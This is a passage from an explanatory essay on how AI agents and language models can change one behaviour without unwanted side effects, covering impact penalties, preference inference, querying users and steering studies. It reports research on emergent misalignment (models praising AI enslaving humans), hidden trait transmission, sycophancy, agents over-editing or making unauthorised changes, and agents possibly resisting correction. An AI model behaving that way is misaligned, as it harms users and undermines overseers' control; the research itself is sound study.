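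Relative reachability treats all states alike, but its penalty still depends on what the designer counts as a separate state. If a designer describes a vase as intact or broken, breaking it makes half of all states unreachable, for a penalty of 0.5. If the designer describes a dimmer switch by its 100 positions, a robot that jams the switch makes 99% of states unreachable, for a penalty of 0.99. Describing the switch as "on" or "off" would reduce that penalty to 0.5. The result in Wellman and Doyle's raincoat example also depends on the framing, but here nobody has to state the framing openly.

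Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the states people value and learning those weights from human feedback. The designer would then again have to find out which changes users object to, by asking them or by inferring it from the state they have left the world in.

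## Finding out which other changes the user minds

"Keep everything else" doesn't specify which other changes the user would mind. An impact penalty discourages every change it can measure, including changes that users would welcome. To protect only what users care about, a designer has to find out what that is. The designer can infer it from the current state of the environment, have the agent keep its options open until somebody corrects it, or ask the user.

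### Reading preferences from the present state

People have usually been using a room for years before a robot arrives in it. If a vase in the middle of the floor is still intact, they have probably been walking round it. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) presents an algorithm based on this observation, called Reward Learning by Simulating the Past.

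The algorithm starts from a single snapshot of the room, s₀. It assumes that somebody called Alice has been acting there for T steps, usually choosing actions that serve her goals but sometimes making mistakes. For each reward function θ that Alice might have, it adds up the probabilities of all the ways she could have produced the snapshot:

p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(history | θ), over all histories that end in s₀

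It then looks for the θ that best explains the snapshot. Alice's reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the number of broken vases, and θ is the set of weights. The robot maximises Alice's inferred reward plus λ times the reward for its task.

Suppose Alice has crossed the room ten times. If she doesn't care about the vase, each crossing has a 50% chance of breaking it, and if she does care, the chance is 1%. The probability that the vase survives all ten crossings is about 0.1% if she doesn't care and 90% if she does, so an intact vase is strong evidence that she cares. After a single crossing, the probabilities would be 50% and 99%, so an intact vase would be much weaker evidence.

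Shah and colleagues compared the algorithm with relative reachability and with a simpler penalty on any deviation from the snapshot:

| Test | Deviation penalty | Relative reachability | Inference from the snapshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vase on the robot's route | passes | passes | passes |
| Toy train moving round a track | fails | passes | passes |
| Apples to pick, but no stated task | fails | fails | passes |
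| Batteries, easy version | passes if the weight is small | passes if the weight is small | passes |
| Batteries, hard version | fails | fails | passes |
| Vase far from Alice's route | passes | passes | fails |

In the toy train test, the robot with the deviation penalty immediately breaks the train to stop it from changing position.

In the battery tests, the train stops after ten steps unless somebody gives it a new battery. Alice started with two batteries, and the snapshot shows the train running and one left. She wants the robot to go to a purple door and the train to keep running. The robot's task reward includes both wishes in the easy version but only the door in the hard version. Both penalties count using up a battery as a side effect, so in the hard version a robot using either penalty lets the train stop. The algorithm instead infers from the missing battery that Alice wants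 the train to run, and the robot delivers the last battery.

It also wrongly infers that Alice dislikes having batteries around, because the snapshot would look almost the same if she just wanted the train to run. The mistake is harmless here, but a robot with the same weights might throw batteries away in a house without a train. Shah and colleagues also doubt whether a robot should take on inferred tasks, since it might do those instead of what Alice asked.

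Alice never had a reason to go near the distant vase, so it would be intact whether or not she cared about it. The algorithm therefore gives broken vases a weight near zero, and the robot walks through the vase on its way to a different door. This happens only when the algorithm knows where Alice started. If the algorithm considers every possible starting point, some of her routes would have passed the vase, so the robot avoids it.

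The assumed length of Alice's history, T, matters too. If T is too short, the algorithm learns little. If T is too long, it still learns what to avoid but underestimates her interest in tasks. For example, if she picked two apples and T is 100 steps, it infers that she didn't want apples much.

A developer could apply the same reasoning to the assistant whose users want shorter answers. Suppose that, without extra training, similar models disclose uncertainty in 10% of the cases where they should. This assistant's 60% then suggests that somebody worked to raise the figure. If every such model writes a closing summary by default, the summary's presence isn't evidence either way about whether anyone wants it. Shah and colleagues give the example of oxygen in the atmosphere, which people need but never had to arrange.

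The inference can also conflict with the request. If an earlier team deliberately trained the assistant to write 300 words, the snapshot is also evidence for long answers. Shah and colleagues handle such conflicts by adding the two rewards and tuning λ. They suggest it might be better to separate Alice's own task from the conditions she respected while doing it, such as not breaking vases, and keep only the conditions. Their algorithm also needs a list of features and a full model of how actions change the world, which they acknowledge is unrealistic outside small test environments.

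### Waiting for a correction

An agent that doesn't know what the user minds can try to avoid doing anything that would matter later. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022) describes this as a game between a human who knows the true objective and an assistant who knows only how probable each objective is. At a random time, the human reveals the true objective, and the assistant then pursues it as well as possible.

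Theorem 2.7 states that the value of the assistant's behaviour before that moment is the sum of two parts. One is the reward it can expect to collect in the meantime, averaged over the plausible objectives. The other is its expected ability to pursue those objectives once it learns which is true. If the human has the same probability p of revealing the objective at every step, Theorem 2.9 reduces the problem to an ordinary reward for each state s:

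R′(s) = (1 − p) × R̄(s) + p × V̄(s)

R̄(s) is the average reward for being in s, and V̄(s) is the average, across objectives, of the highest total reward the assistant could get from s. The assistant also discounts later rewards more heavily, by (1 − p)γ instead of γ, because it may learn the true objective before it reaches them.

Suppose that breaking a vase earns the robot 0.1 more before the correction, and that an intact vase is worth 1 afterwards if the true objective involves flowers. If one plausible objective in five involves flowers, breaking the vase loses 0.2 in expected future value, so the robot should go around it. If only one in twenty does, the expected loss is 0.05 and the robot should break it. The designer therefore still has to judge what users are likely to want, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge that these probabilities are hard to specify. The future-task method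 from the previous section is roughly the special case in which every state is equally likely to be the goal.

Turner and colleagues used the game to test attainable utility preservation (AUP), which penalises changes in how well an agent could pursue other goals. They ran agents with and without the penalty in two gridworlds, revealed a new objective at step 10, and compared total scores. With 1,000 random objectives, the AUP agent did better on 78% in the world where the agent can wedge a crate in a corner, but on only 49% in the world where it can bump into a person. Turner and colleagues aren't sure why the results differ so much. When the true objective penalised the side effect, the AUP agent scored 472 and 495 points more in the two worlds. When the true objective rewarded the side effect, it scored only 2 and 20 points less, because it could still cause the side effect after the correction.

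The game assumes that the human's announcement always gets through. Turner and colleagues warn that, to stay capable, a real agent might resist correction or go somewhere it is hard to correct.

For the assistant, waiting means releasing the short version, keeping the old one available, and acting on complaints. This works for changes that users notice. But a nurse who doesn't know that a drug warning was left out won't complain, and restoring the old assistant doesn't help a patient who has already taken the wrong dose.

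### Choosing what to ask

Asking can settle the matter before any harm occurs, but nobody wants to answer a question about every object in a building. In 2018, Zhang, Durfee and Singh, in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, worked out how an agent can choose a few questions. It sorts the features of its environment into three groups:

- *Free* features, which it knows it may change, such as its own position.
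- *Locked* features, which it knows it must not change.
- *Unknown* features, which it treats as locked until the user gives permission.

The agent first drops questions whose answers couldn't affect its plans. In the paper's example, a robot has to turn off a switch. The quickest route dirties a carpet, and the alternatives involve opening a door and perhaps moving one of two boxes. The robot doesn't ask about a third box because it isn't on any route the robot would choose, however the user answered.

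If the agent may ask about only k features, it chooses the set of questions with the smallest maximum regret. Let C be the changes that the user would accept. Let u(Q, C) be the value of the agent's best plan after asking the questions in Q, when it changes only what the user has just permitted. The maximum regret of Q is then

MR(Q) = the largest value of u(Q′, C) − u(Q, C)

over every other set Q′ of k questions and every possible C. In other words, it is the most the agent could lose by asking these questions instead of better ones.

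Take the assistant again. Suppose the developer has built five versions, and the summaries refer back to the worked examples and quotations, so neither can go unless the summaries do:

| Version | What it leaves out | Words saved per answer |
|---|---|---|
| A | Only padding that nobody wants | 0 (the point of comparison) |
| B | Closing summaries | 50 |
| C | Summaries and worked examples | 90 |
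| D | Summaries and quotations | 80 |
| E | Explanations of the reasoning | 120 |

The developer can ask users about two of the four features in doubt. There are six possible pairs:

| Questions | Worst case | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and summaries | Users would give up summaries and examples, but not reasoning | 90 − 50 = 40 words |
| Reasoning and examples, or reasoning and quotations | The same | 90 − 0 = 90 words |
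| Any of the three pairs without reasoning | Users would give up only the reasoning | 120 − 0 = 120 words |

The developer should therefore ask about reasoning and summaries. Permission to drop the examples is useless without permission to drop the summaries.

Minimax regret ignores how likely each answer is. Suppose the developer thinks there is a 5% chance that users would give up the reasoning, and an 80% chance that they would give up each of the other features. Asking about reasoning and summaries then saves 44 words on average, while asking about summaries and examples saves about 66. Minimax regret is sensible when the developer has no idea what users will answer, but it can waste a question when the answer is nearly certain.

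Zhang and colleagues tested their method on 1,500 random layouts of ten carpets on a small grid. It always found the best questions by the minimax standard, and it was faster than an exhaustive search. Its advantage over a simpler greedy method was largest when the robot could ask about four carpets and all ten were relevant. When the robot could ask about nearly everything, the choice of questions hardly mattered.

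The agent uses this method to try to improve on a plan it already knows is safe. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) covers the case where the agent doesn't have such a plan. Suppose a robot has two possible routes. Both require opening a door, and then one requires crossing a rug and the other requires moving a box. There is a 50% chance that the user allows opening the door, a 60% chance that they allow crossing the rug, and a 60% chance that they allow moving the box.

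Asking about the door first takes 1.7 questions on average, compared with 2.24 when starting with the rug or the box, even though the user is more likely to say yes to those. Half the time the user says no to the door, which rules out both routes with one question. Otherwise the robot asks about the rug, and asks about the box only if the user wants to protect the rug. The average is therefore 1 + 0.5 × (1 + 0.4) = 1.7.

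Both papers assume that the user understands the features and that an answer about one feature implies nothing about another. The basic method also treats permission as all or nothing. A nurse might accept fewer caveats in general but want every caveat kept in answers about dosage, so "May the assistant drop caveats?" is too broad a question. Zhang and colleagues' 2018 paper discusses finer permissions, such as letting a robot open a door if it closes the door afterwards. These make the questions more useful but increase the number of possible questions.

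### When a question is worth its cost

A simple calculation shows when to ask. Let q be the probability that the user minds a change, G the gain if they don't mind, L the loss if they do, and c the cost of asking. The options have these expected values:

- Make the change without asking: (1 − q)G − qL
- Leave things alone: 0
- Ask, and make the change only if the user agrees: (1 − q)G − c

Asking is better than going ahead when qL > c, and better than leaving things alone when (1 − q)G > c.

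Suppose asking a question loses 1 point, removing either a closing summary or a drug warning gains 20, and there is a 10% chance that the user minds each removal. If a user who minds loses 5 points when the summary is removed, the expected loss is 0.5, so the developer should remove it without asking. If a user who minds loses 1,000 points when the drug warning is removed, the expected loss is 100, so the developer should ask first. Zhang and colleagues' agent never changes an unknown feature without permission, which amounts to treating every such loss, L, as infinite.

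Making a change easy to undo lowers L, so it can replace some questions. The burden of asking also depends on who asks. A developer can put a question to a few dozen users and apply the answer to millions of conversations, though that sample may not include the nurse. An agent tidying somebody's inbox has to interrupt that person. This difference favours asking more questions before release, especially about pairs of versions that the users' statements leave unranked.

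### What developers tell their models to do

Developers also state these ideas in plain language. OpenAI added two rules for agents to its Model Spec in September 2025, one about staying within an agreed scope and one about side effects, according to its *Model Release Notes*.

The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec defines a scope by which sub-goals the agent may pursue, which side effects the user accepts, and when the agent must stop and check. The agent may not go beyond the scope, even if that seems best for the user. Under this rule, a robot that had agreed only to go to the purple door would have to ask before putting the last battery in the train.

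The same edition combines inference, waiting and asking. The model should assume that users want roughly what an "average, reasonable human being" wants, and shouldn't ask trivial questions. It should prefer actions that it can easily reverse, and make backups before taking actions that it can't. When it is unsure about an action that could be harmful, it should ask. In one example, a user wants an agent to delete old promotional emails and unsubscribe from unread newsletters. The agent offers to archive the emails instead, and to show the user the list of newsletters before unsubscribing. The edition also warns that constant requests for confirmation could train users to approve everything, so asking would no longer protect them.

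OpenAI updated its Model Spec in December 2025 and August 2026, and published a reorganised edition on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values well enough to handle situations their instructions don't cover. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports a new subsection on using conversations, memories and other context as evidence of what people want. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the new edition similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. He objects that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. Deciding whether a request to make a text shorter permits dropping a caveat is one such case.

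Written rules don't guarantee the behaviour they describe. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) sets out the values and behaviour Anthropic wants from its models, but warns that training is difficult and that Claude may not always live up to the document.

Scope needs its own test because a programming agent's code can still pass every test when the agent has changed too much. In another example from OpenAI's October 2025 edition, a user asks an agent to fix a memory leak, and the agent adds the missing instruction that frees the memory. An agent that also renamed variables and reorganised the file would be *over-editing*. The user would have more changes to review and more places to look for new bugs.

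A test that checks only whether the program works can't detect this. GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* notes that OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.3 Codex, a programming model, discusses avoiding data destruction but doesn't clearly evaluate whether the model stays within an agreed scope or pauses for clarification when it should.

Asking the user could help other kinds of agents too. Many of the unauthorised changes in *Task Success Is Not Enough* came from ambiguous requests, though agents also made some when the request was clear.

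## Why changing one behaviour of a language model changes others

Even a developer who has asked users what they would mind losing still has to find a change that shortens the model's answers and does nothing else. A language model's behaviour comes from billions of numerical weights, and no single weight controls length. Developers therefore collect examples of short and long answers and use software to find what distinguishes them. This produces a learned attribute model, which may capture other differences between the examples besides length.

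### How correlated attributes get in

The simplest learned attribute model is a *steering direction*. Each layer of a language model produces a list of numbers, called activations, as the model processes text. The developer runs the model on short examples and on long ones, averages the activations for each group, and subtracts the average for the long examples from the average for the short ones. Adding a multiple of this difference, the steering direction, to the activations while the model writes shortens its answers without retraining.

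Suppose the activations for an example are the sum of a common part c, a part s if the answer is short, and a part o if it omits uncertainty. Suppose also that 80% of the short examples omit uncertainty, but only 30% of the long ones do. Then:

- Average of the short examples: c + s + 0.8o
- Average of the long examples: c + 0.3o
- Difference: s + 0.5o

The direction for "short" therefore includes the direction for "omits uncertainty" with a weight of one half. Collecting more examples in the same proportions doesn't remove this weight, because it comes from the proportions rather than from chance. It falls to zero only if both groups omit uncertainty equally often, as they would if the developer used pairs of examples that differ only in length. Every other attribute is included in the same way, weighted by the difference between how often the two groups have it. The developer can balance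 only the attributes that somebody thought to check.

A *reward model* learns from comparisons. People, or another language model, say which of two answers is better, and the reward model learns to give the better one a higher score. Take a very simple reward model that adds a weight w₁ if an answer is short and a weight w₂ if it omits uncertainty. Suppose every short answer in the data omits uncertainty and no long answer does. The short answer's lead over the long one is then always w₁ + w₂, so the comparisons determine only the sum of the weights. If the best-fitting sum is 2, all of these reward models fit equally well:

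| Weights (short, omits) | Short, omits | Long, discloses | Short, discloses | Long, omits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 and 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 and 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Users may want shorter answers that keep their caveats, while the preference data only compares long answers with caveats to short answers without them. A reward model can fit this data by rewarding brevity, the absence of caveats, or a mix of the two. These rewards can score both kinds of answer in the data the same, but they differ on long answers without caveats and on short answers with caveats, which are what the users want. Many training methods favour small weights, and splitting the weight evenly between the two features gives the smallest sum of squares. A model optimised against that reward gets as much reward for dropping a caveat as for shortening the answer.

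If the two attributes sometimes occur separately, as in the 80% and 30% example, a reward model can separate their effects better than a steering direction can. The data then include short answers that disclose uncertainty and long ones that don't, so with enough comparisons the software can estimate a weight for each attribute. Computing a steering direction by subtracting averages doesn't separate the two effects, however many examples are used.

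*Fine-tuning* continues a model's training on a set of example answers, changing its weights so that similar answers become more probable. Because the model learns to imitate the examples, its behaviour changes where they differ from the present assistant's answers. If the present assistant discloses uncertainty in 60% of the cases where it should, and 80% of the new short examples omit it, a model that imitates them perfectly will disclose it in only 20% of those cases.

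Reading the training examples doesn't always show what a model will learn from them. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers fine-tuned a model only on number sequences written by another model that had become *misaligned*, meaning it behaved in harmful ways nobody intended. They had removed every sequence that contained one of 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666, but the training could still make the new model misaligned.

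### Sixty-seven behaviours, steered one at a time

Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured these side effects most systematically, in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*. They listed 67 behaviours, from showing empathy to adding security checks to code, and made a steering direction for each from about 50 pairs of prompts. They then steered three openly available models and recorded the effects on all 67 behaviours in a *cross-effect matrix*, with a row for each steered behaviour and a column for each measured one.

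To fill in one row of the matrix, Ong and colleagues steered the model at five strengths, from a push against the behaviour to an equally strong push towards it, staying within the range where the text was coherent. At each strength, the model answered 96 prompts four times. The prompts covered six contexts, such as coding, emotional support and requests that might be harmful, because a behaviour can change only where it could appear. Another language model scored every answer on all 67 behaviours, nearly always from 1 to 4. For each prompt and behaviour, they fitted a straight line to the scores as steering strength increased. Each matrix entry is the average slope over the 96 prompts. Multiplying it by the width of the steering range gives the total change in score. For example, if the average score for disclosing uncertainty rises from 2.0 to 2.3 as the push towards thoroughness goes from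 its lowest setting to its highest, the effect is +0.3.

Each matrix took about 128,000 answers. Ong and colleagues counted two behaviours as coupled only if the effect passed a statistical test that corrects for the thousands of entries they checked.

| | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviours that steering reliably changed | 52 | 52 | 47 |
| Share of tested pairs that are coupled | 33% | 49% | 50% |
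| Average side effects per steered behaviour | 22 | 32 | 33 |
| Median size of a side effect, in points | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Variance explained by the largest pattern | 64% | 64% | 65% |

Adding a random direction, even at several times the usual strength, changed scores by only about 0.007 points, so disturbing the activations isn't enough to produce effects of this size. The number of side effects varies widely with the behaviour being steered. On Gemma-3-4B, steering the model to show initiative changed 36 other behaviours, while steering it to detect harmful intent changed 9.

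The largest pattern runs from elaborate answers, in which the model volunteers suggestions, gives examples and builds up an explanation in stages, to short, punchy ones. Unfortunately for the users in our example, the change they want lies along this pattern, which moves the most other behaviours. Of the 67 behaviours, the closest to their request is a tendency to give minimal answers. Steering this tendency over its full range on Gemma-3-4B lowered the score for giving examples by 0.92 points and for initiative by 0.90, among the largest effects in that matrix.

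About half of the individual couplings remain largely unchanged when Ong and colleagues remove the pattern from the data. Differences in response length explain at most 19% of the variation in the side effects, so the pattern isn't just a result of word count. It comes from the steering, since the largest pattern in the 67 scores explains only about 10% of the variance in ordinary answers from the same models. Behaviours that move together under steering often vary separately without it.

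The measured sizes cover pushes in both directions, so a developer who starts with the unsteered model and pushes one way should expect roughly half the total change. The scores come from a language model. A second model from another company ranked the answers almost identically, but there is less evidence that people would agree with the scores. One of the researchers rated 20 answers for each of 15 important behaviours without seeing the scores, and for only four behaviours did the agreement reach the target set in advance.

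### Effects that run in opposite directions

When pushing behaviour A raises behaviour B, pushing B often doesn't raise A. Among pairs in which each behaviour significantly affects the other, 18% to 26% have effects with opposite signs, depending on the model. On Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness makes the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty makes it less thorough.

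Researchers have tried to predict side effects from the *cosine similarity* of two steering directions, A and B, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. This number is the same whichever direction comes first, so it gives the same prediction for A's effect on B as for B's effect on A. When those effects have opposite signs, one of the predictions must be wrong.

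A small example shows how the signs of side effects can differ. Suppose a model has only two activations, x and y. Its thoroughness is x − 0.4y, and its disclosure is 0.5x + y. Steering towards thoroughness adds 1 to x, which raises thoroughness by 1 and disclosure by 0.5. Steering towards disclosure adds 1 to y, which raises disclosure by 1 and lowers thoroughness by 0.4. These side effects depend on how the rest of the model uses the activations, and comparing the two steering directions gives no information about that. The directions are at right angles, so their similarity is 0, which would wrongly suggest that there are no side effects. Ong and colleagues' method for forecasting side effects before steering therefore describes the steered behaviour and the affected one in different ways.

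In their data, ordinary cosine similarity explains at most 19% of the variation in side effects. The best of several refinements reaches 23%, but which one is best differs between models, and a developer would need the full matrix to identify it. A direction's similarity to the refusal direction also shows no positive correlation with its actual effect on refusals, so a developer can't conclude that a change leaves refusals alone because the two directions look unrelated.

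### Safety, culture and agency

*SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2026) studied fewer targets but used established tests instead of a single judge. It applied five steering methods to three models, targeting refusals, hallucination (making things up) or bias, and then tested the models on 18 datasets covering nine areas of safety. Its entanglement score is the square root of the average squared change on tests outside the target area. If four other tests change by 1, 1, 1 and 9 points, the score is about 4.6, although the average change is 3. Squaring gives large changes more weight and counts improvements as much as losses. Like many impact penalties, the score doesn't account for whether anyone minds the change.

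Social behaviours, such as flattering users and prolonging conversations unnecessarily, were the most vulnerable, with losses of up to 76%. Reasoning hardly changed, with entanglement below 2%, so a developer who ran only reasoning tests would wrongly conclude that the steering had changed nothing else. Some effects also changed direction between models. Steering against hallucination moved political views by as much as 28% to the left in one model and 25% to the right in another, so a side effect measured on one model may not predict what happens in the next.

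Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026), in *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, looked closely at a single pair of attributes. The World Values Survey, a long-running international poll, places societies on two axes. One runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from valuing security to valuing self-expression. Dang and colleagues gave models everyday dilemmas, such as whether a company should replace religious holidays with elective ones, and used the probabilities of the two possible answers to place each model on both axes. They then steered the models along one axis at a time and calculated an *entanglement ratio*:

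E = change on the other axis / change on the intended axis

The ratio compares the absolute sizes of the side effect and the intended change, so 0 means no side effect and 1 means the two are equally large. The three models' average ratios ranged from 0.72 to 0.81. Combining steering with a prompt that described a person from the target country reduced Llama's ratio from 0.72 to 0.53, but the other two models improved only slightly.

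A third study asked whether the traits a developer names exist separately in the model at all. Yap (2026), in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, made steering directions for five traits of a software agent and tested them on 50 tasks. The table gives effects in standard deviations:

| Steered towards | Effect on that trait | Largest effect on another trait |
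|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | +0.94 | Tool use, +1.00 |
| Eagerness to use tools | +0.62 | Autonomy, +0.68 |
| Persistence | −0.52 | Autonomy, +1.29 |
| Risk calibration | +0.40 | Autonomy, +1.29 |
| Deference to the user | −0.52 | Tool use, +0.75 |

None of the five directions had its largest effect on its own trait, and the one for deference made the agent less deferential. Yap concludes that all five mainly move the agent along one axis, from asking the user to acting alone. The directions are almost at right angles, with similarities below 0.09, so different changes to the activations led to much the same behaviour. But the traits weren't wholly interchangeable. Steering for autonomy made the agent run code in nearly half of its actions, while stronger steering for tool use made it search the web 88% of the time.

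The measurements exaggerate the overlap somewhat. Yap counts an agent as autonomous if it never asks the user anything and as deferential if it does, so those two scores must move in opposite directions. An agent that does nothing also counts as autonomous, which inflates the figures for the persistence and risk calibration directions, since these mostly stopped the agent from asking without getting it to do more. The better evidence of overlap is that the directions for autonomy, tool use and deference all increased tool use, which Yap counted separately. The results also come from only one model.

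### Fine-tuning on one behaviour

Steering is imprecise, and a developer might hope that carefully chosen training examples would work better. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tried something very close to "change this, keep everything else". They rewrote answers from real conversations to sound warmer while trying to keep the content the same, then fine-tuned five models on the results.

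The warm models answered questions about facts, medicine and conspiracy theories incorrectly more often than the originals did, by an average of 7.4 percentage points. The gap grew to 11 points when users mentioned a mistaken belief, and to about 12 when they said they were sad. Scores on general tests of knowledge and mathematics barely changed, except in the smallest model.

Ibrahim and colleagues checked two other explanations. The warm answers were shorter, but allowing for length reduced the average gap only to 7.0 points. Fine-tuning three of the models on cold, direct versions of the same answers produced error rates close to the originals' or lower, so fine-tuning itself wasn't the cause. Their explanation is that people who want to seem warm often avoid contradicting others, and that the models had learned this association from human writing before fine-tuning. Rewriting the examples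 can't remove a correlation that is already in the model. But the examples may also have contained part of the correlation, because the rewritten answers used validating language, which is close to agreeing with people.

The association can be much broader. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks in which the assistant supplied code with security flaws and didn't mention them. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to programming, sometimes asserting that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no misaligned answers to these questions. With the more capable GPT-4.1, the rate after fine-tuning was about 50%. Betley and colleagues call this effect *emergent misalignment*.

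One of their control experiments works like the missing rows in the reward example. In the original training set, the code was always insecure and the assistant was always harming a user who trusted it. In the control set, the code was the same, but the user had asked for insecure code, for instance to teach a class. Models trained on that set didn't become broadly misaligned. Betley and colleagues suggest that the assistant's apparent intent matters, not just the content of its answers. The original examples fitted both "write insecure code" and "be the kind of assistant that harms people", and training on them strengthened both.

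Stopping the training early doesn't look like a solution, because the model's skill at the task and its misalignment were too closely linked. Misaligned answers were also more common when a question resembled the training examples, such as when it asked for an answer formatted as a computer program. The side effects of a change can therefore vary with the kind of prompt.

### Couplings that training documents create

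A model can learn such associations from its training documents. Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) created some on purpose in *Behavioral Couplings*. They invented a character called Ducky, who explains science like a playful rubber duck and also discourages people from having human friends. They trained a model on 1,000 documents about Ducky, including encyclopedia entries, news articles and extracts from novels, mixed with ordinary web text. Then they fine-tuned it on 1,000 questions and answers that showed only the rubber-duck style. The model began urging users to let their friendships fade, though none of those questions and answers mentioned friendship.

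Across three invented characters and two models, the second behaviour appeared in 23% to 93% of answers to questions designed to bring it out. It never appeared after training on the documents alone or after fine-tuning alone. In this experiment, a developer could have inspected the fine-tuning examples and tested the model beforehand, found nothing wrong with either, and still ended up with the side effect.

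Hahm and colleagues found that the couplings are selective. Fine-tuning one of the models on a similar behaviour that the documents didn't describe, such as liking eagles when the character liked owls, brought out the second behaviour in at most 10% of answers. The couplings can also form chains. Another set of documents described a different character, who discouraged friendships and recommended whisky. When a model trained on both sets was then trained on only the rubber-duck examples, it recommended whisky in 64% of answers, although no document mentioned rubber ducks and whisky together.

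Prompting and steering can also trigger the second behaviour, as fine-tuning does. A system prompt that asked for the first behaviour brought out the second in roughly half of the answers, and so did steering at some settings. Hahm and colleagues then removed the part of the steering direction that overlapped with the direction for the second behaviour. The second behaviour still appeared, at a maximum rate of 60% to 80% of answers, depending on the character. This agrees with Ong and colleagues' finding that the similarity of two directions poorly predicts their effects.

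The documents made the connection unusually explicit. The instructions for writing those about the character who likes owls and acacia trees included, for example, the rule that anyone who prefers another animal also prefers another tree. Real training text rarely contains such rules, and Hahm and colleagues leave open whether couplings form in the same way at realistic scale. Each rate also comes from only ten questions, asked ten times.

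The results weaken a natural safeguard for the assistant. A developer might fine-tune the model on short answers that keep every caveat, which protects the caveats in its answers to similar questions. But if the training questions are about cooking and travel, and the model has read a lot about brusque experts who never admit doubt, its answers about drug doses could still lose their caveats.

### When the model's attributes aren't the user's

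The model may not have a separate representation for each of the four attributes users care about. Siu and colleagues suggest one possible reason, *superposition*, in which a model represents more concepts than its activations have independent directions, so changing one concept disturbs others. Their experiments didn't test this hypothesis.

Whatever the reason, a developer may be unable to build an assistant that gives short answers but sounds as expert as one that gives long answers. This resembles Doyle and Wellman's world in which people are short exactly when they are fat.

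Suppose a push towards brevity removes 150 words from an average answer and 10 points of expert tone. The developer could add a second push, towards expertise, to restore the tone. If it adds 10 points of tone and 60 words, the answer ends up 90 words shorter with its tone unchanged, and making both pushes about two-thirds stronger would bring the reduction to 150 words. But if the push towards expertise adds 150 words, the two pushes cancel out. The model then has one attribute, something like "elaborate", where users see two, and no combination of these pushes shortens the answers while keeping the tone. When Cho and colleagues asked for answers that were both concise and expert, the result was close to this case, hardly more concise than an ordinary answer.

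A developer who wants to keep more attributes fixed eventually runs out of independent adjustments. Ong and colleagues estimate that the side effects on each of their models amount to about five independent patterns, compared with 23 to 26 when they shuffle the same numbers. As a rough rule, five independent adjustments can meet five requirements, so a developer who halves the length can hold four other behaviours fixed, not 66. The limit isn't strict, because the developer can also use weaker patterns, but these need stronger adjustments, and the text stops making sense if the adjustments are too strong. This calculation also assumes that the effects of several adjustments add up, which Ong and colleagues didn't test because they steered one behaviour at a time.

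With a given method, the developer may therefore be unable to change one behaviour and hold the rest fixed. Every available version then loses something, and the users' statements may not determine whether any of them is better or worse than the present assistant. This doesn't prove that a better version is impossible. Steering adds one direction at one layer, while fine-tuning can change every weight in the model, so a failure with one method doesn't rule out success with the other.

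### Couplings that come from the meaning of the words

Many of these couplings arguably come from conflicts between the behaviours themselves rather than from faults in the model. A minimal answer has no room for examples, and an agent that acts alone can't also ask permission. Some of the largest effects in the cross-effect matrix seem to be of this kind. Ong and colleagues' judge scores minimal answers by whether the model avoids volunteering anything the user didn't ask for, and scores initiative by whether it volunteers such things, so a model that gains on the first more or less has to lose on the second.

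Ong and colleagues found that meaning doesn't explain the matrix as a whole. The similarity of two behaviours' descriptions has a correlation of only 0.07 to 0.10 with their side effects on each other. Pairs of behaviours that almost never occur together in ordinary answers make up about 12% to 17% of all pairs, depending on the model, and about the same share of the coupled ones, so they are no more likely to be coupled than other pairs.

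The effects with opposite signs are also hard to explain by meaning. If being thorough included admitting uncertainty, steering a model towards admitting uncertainty shouldn't make it less thorough. And "hallucination" means the same thing for every model, yet steering against it shifted the models' politics in different directions.

Other couplings reflect facts about people. In the World Values Survey, countries with more secular values also tend to value self-expression more, with a correlation of 0.47. Dang and colleagues point out that the entanglement in their models may mirror this. It may also be stronger than in the survey. If countries varied equally on both axes, a one-point difference on one axis would go with an average difference of about half a point on the other, while steering the models one point on one axis moved them about three quarters of a point on the other. A correlation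 between countries also doesn't make the two values inseparable. A person can be secular and still put security first, and a user may want an assistant that reflects that.

The reason two behaviours change together affects what the developer should do about it. A developer who wants minimal answers has to drop unrequested suggestions from the list of things to keep, because minimal answers exclude them by definition. But if one model loses its expert tone when its answers get shorter and another doesn't, short answers don't require losing that tone, and the developer has good reason to try another way of shortening the answers.

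## Training for one attribute while holding others fixed

A developer who wants a model to learn only brevity can start with the training data. In the earlier reward-model example, every short answer omitted uncertainty and every long one disclosed it, so the comparisons couldn't separate the two attributes. Suppose the developer instead cuts a 300-word answer to 150 words, keeps its caveat, and records that users prefer the short version. That record is a ceteris paribus comparison because the two answers differ only in length.

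Most reward models learn from such pairs through the Bradley–Terry model, which turns a difference between two scores into the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(score of A − score of B), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

If the score is a weighted sum of attributes, whatever the two answers share cancels out. The new pair therefore isolates the weight on brevity. But a preference for short answers doesn't include a preference for keeping caveats, so the developer needs other kinds of pair as well:

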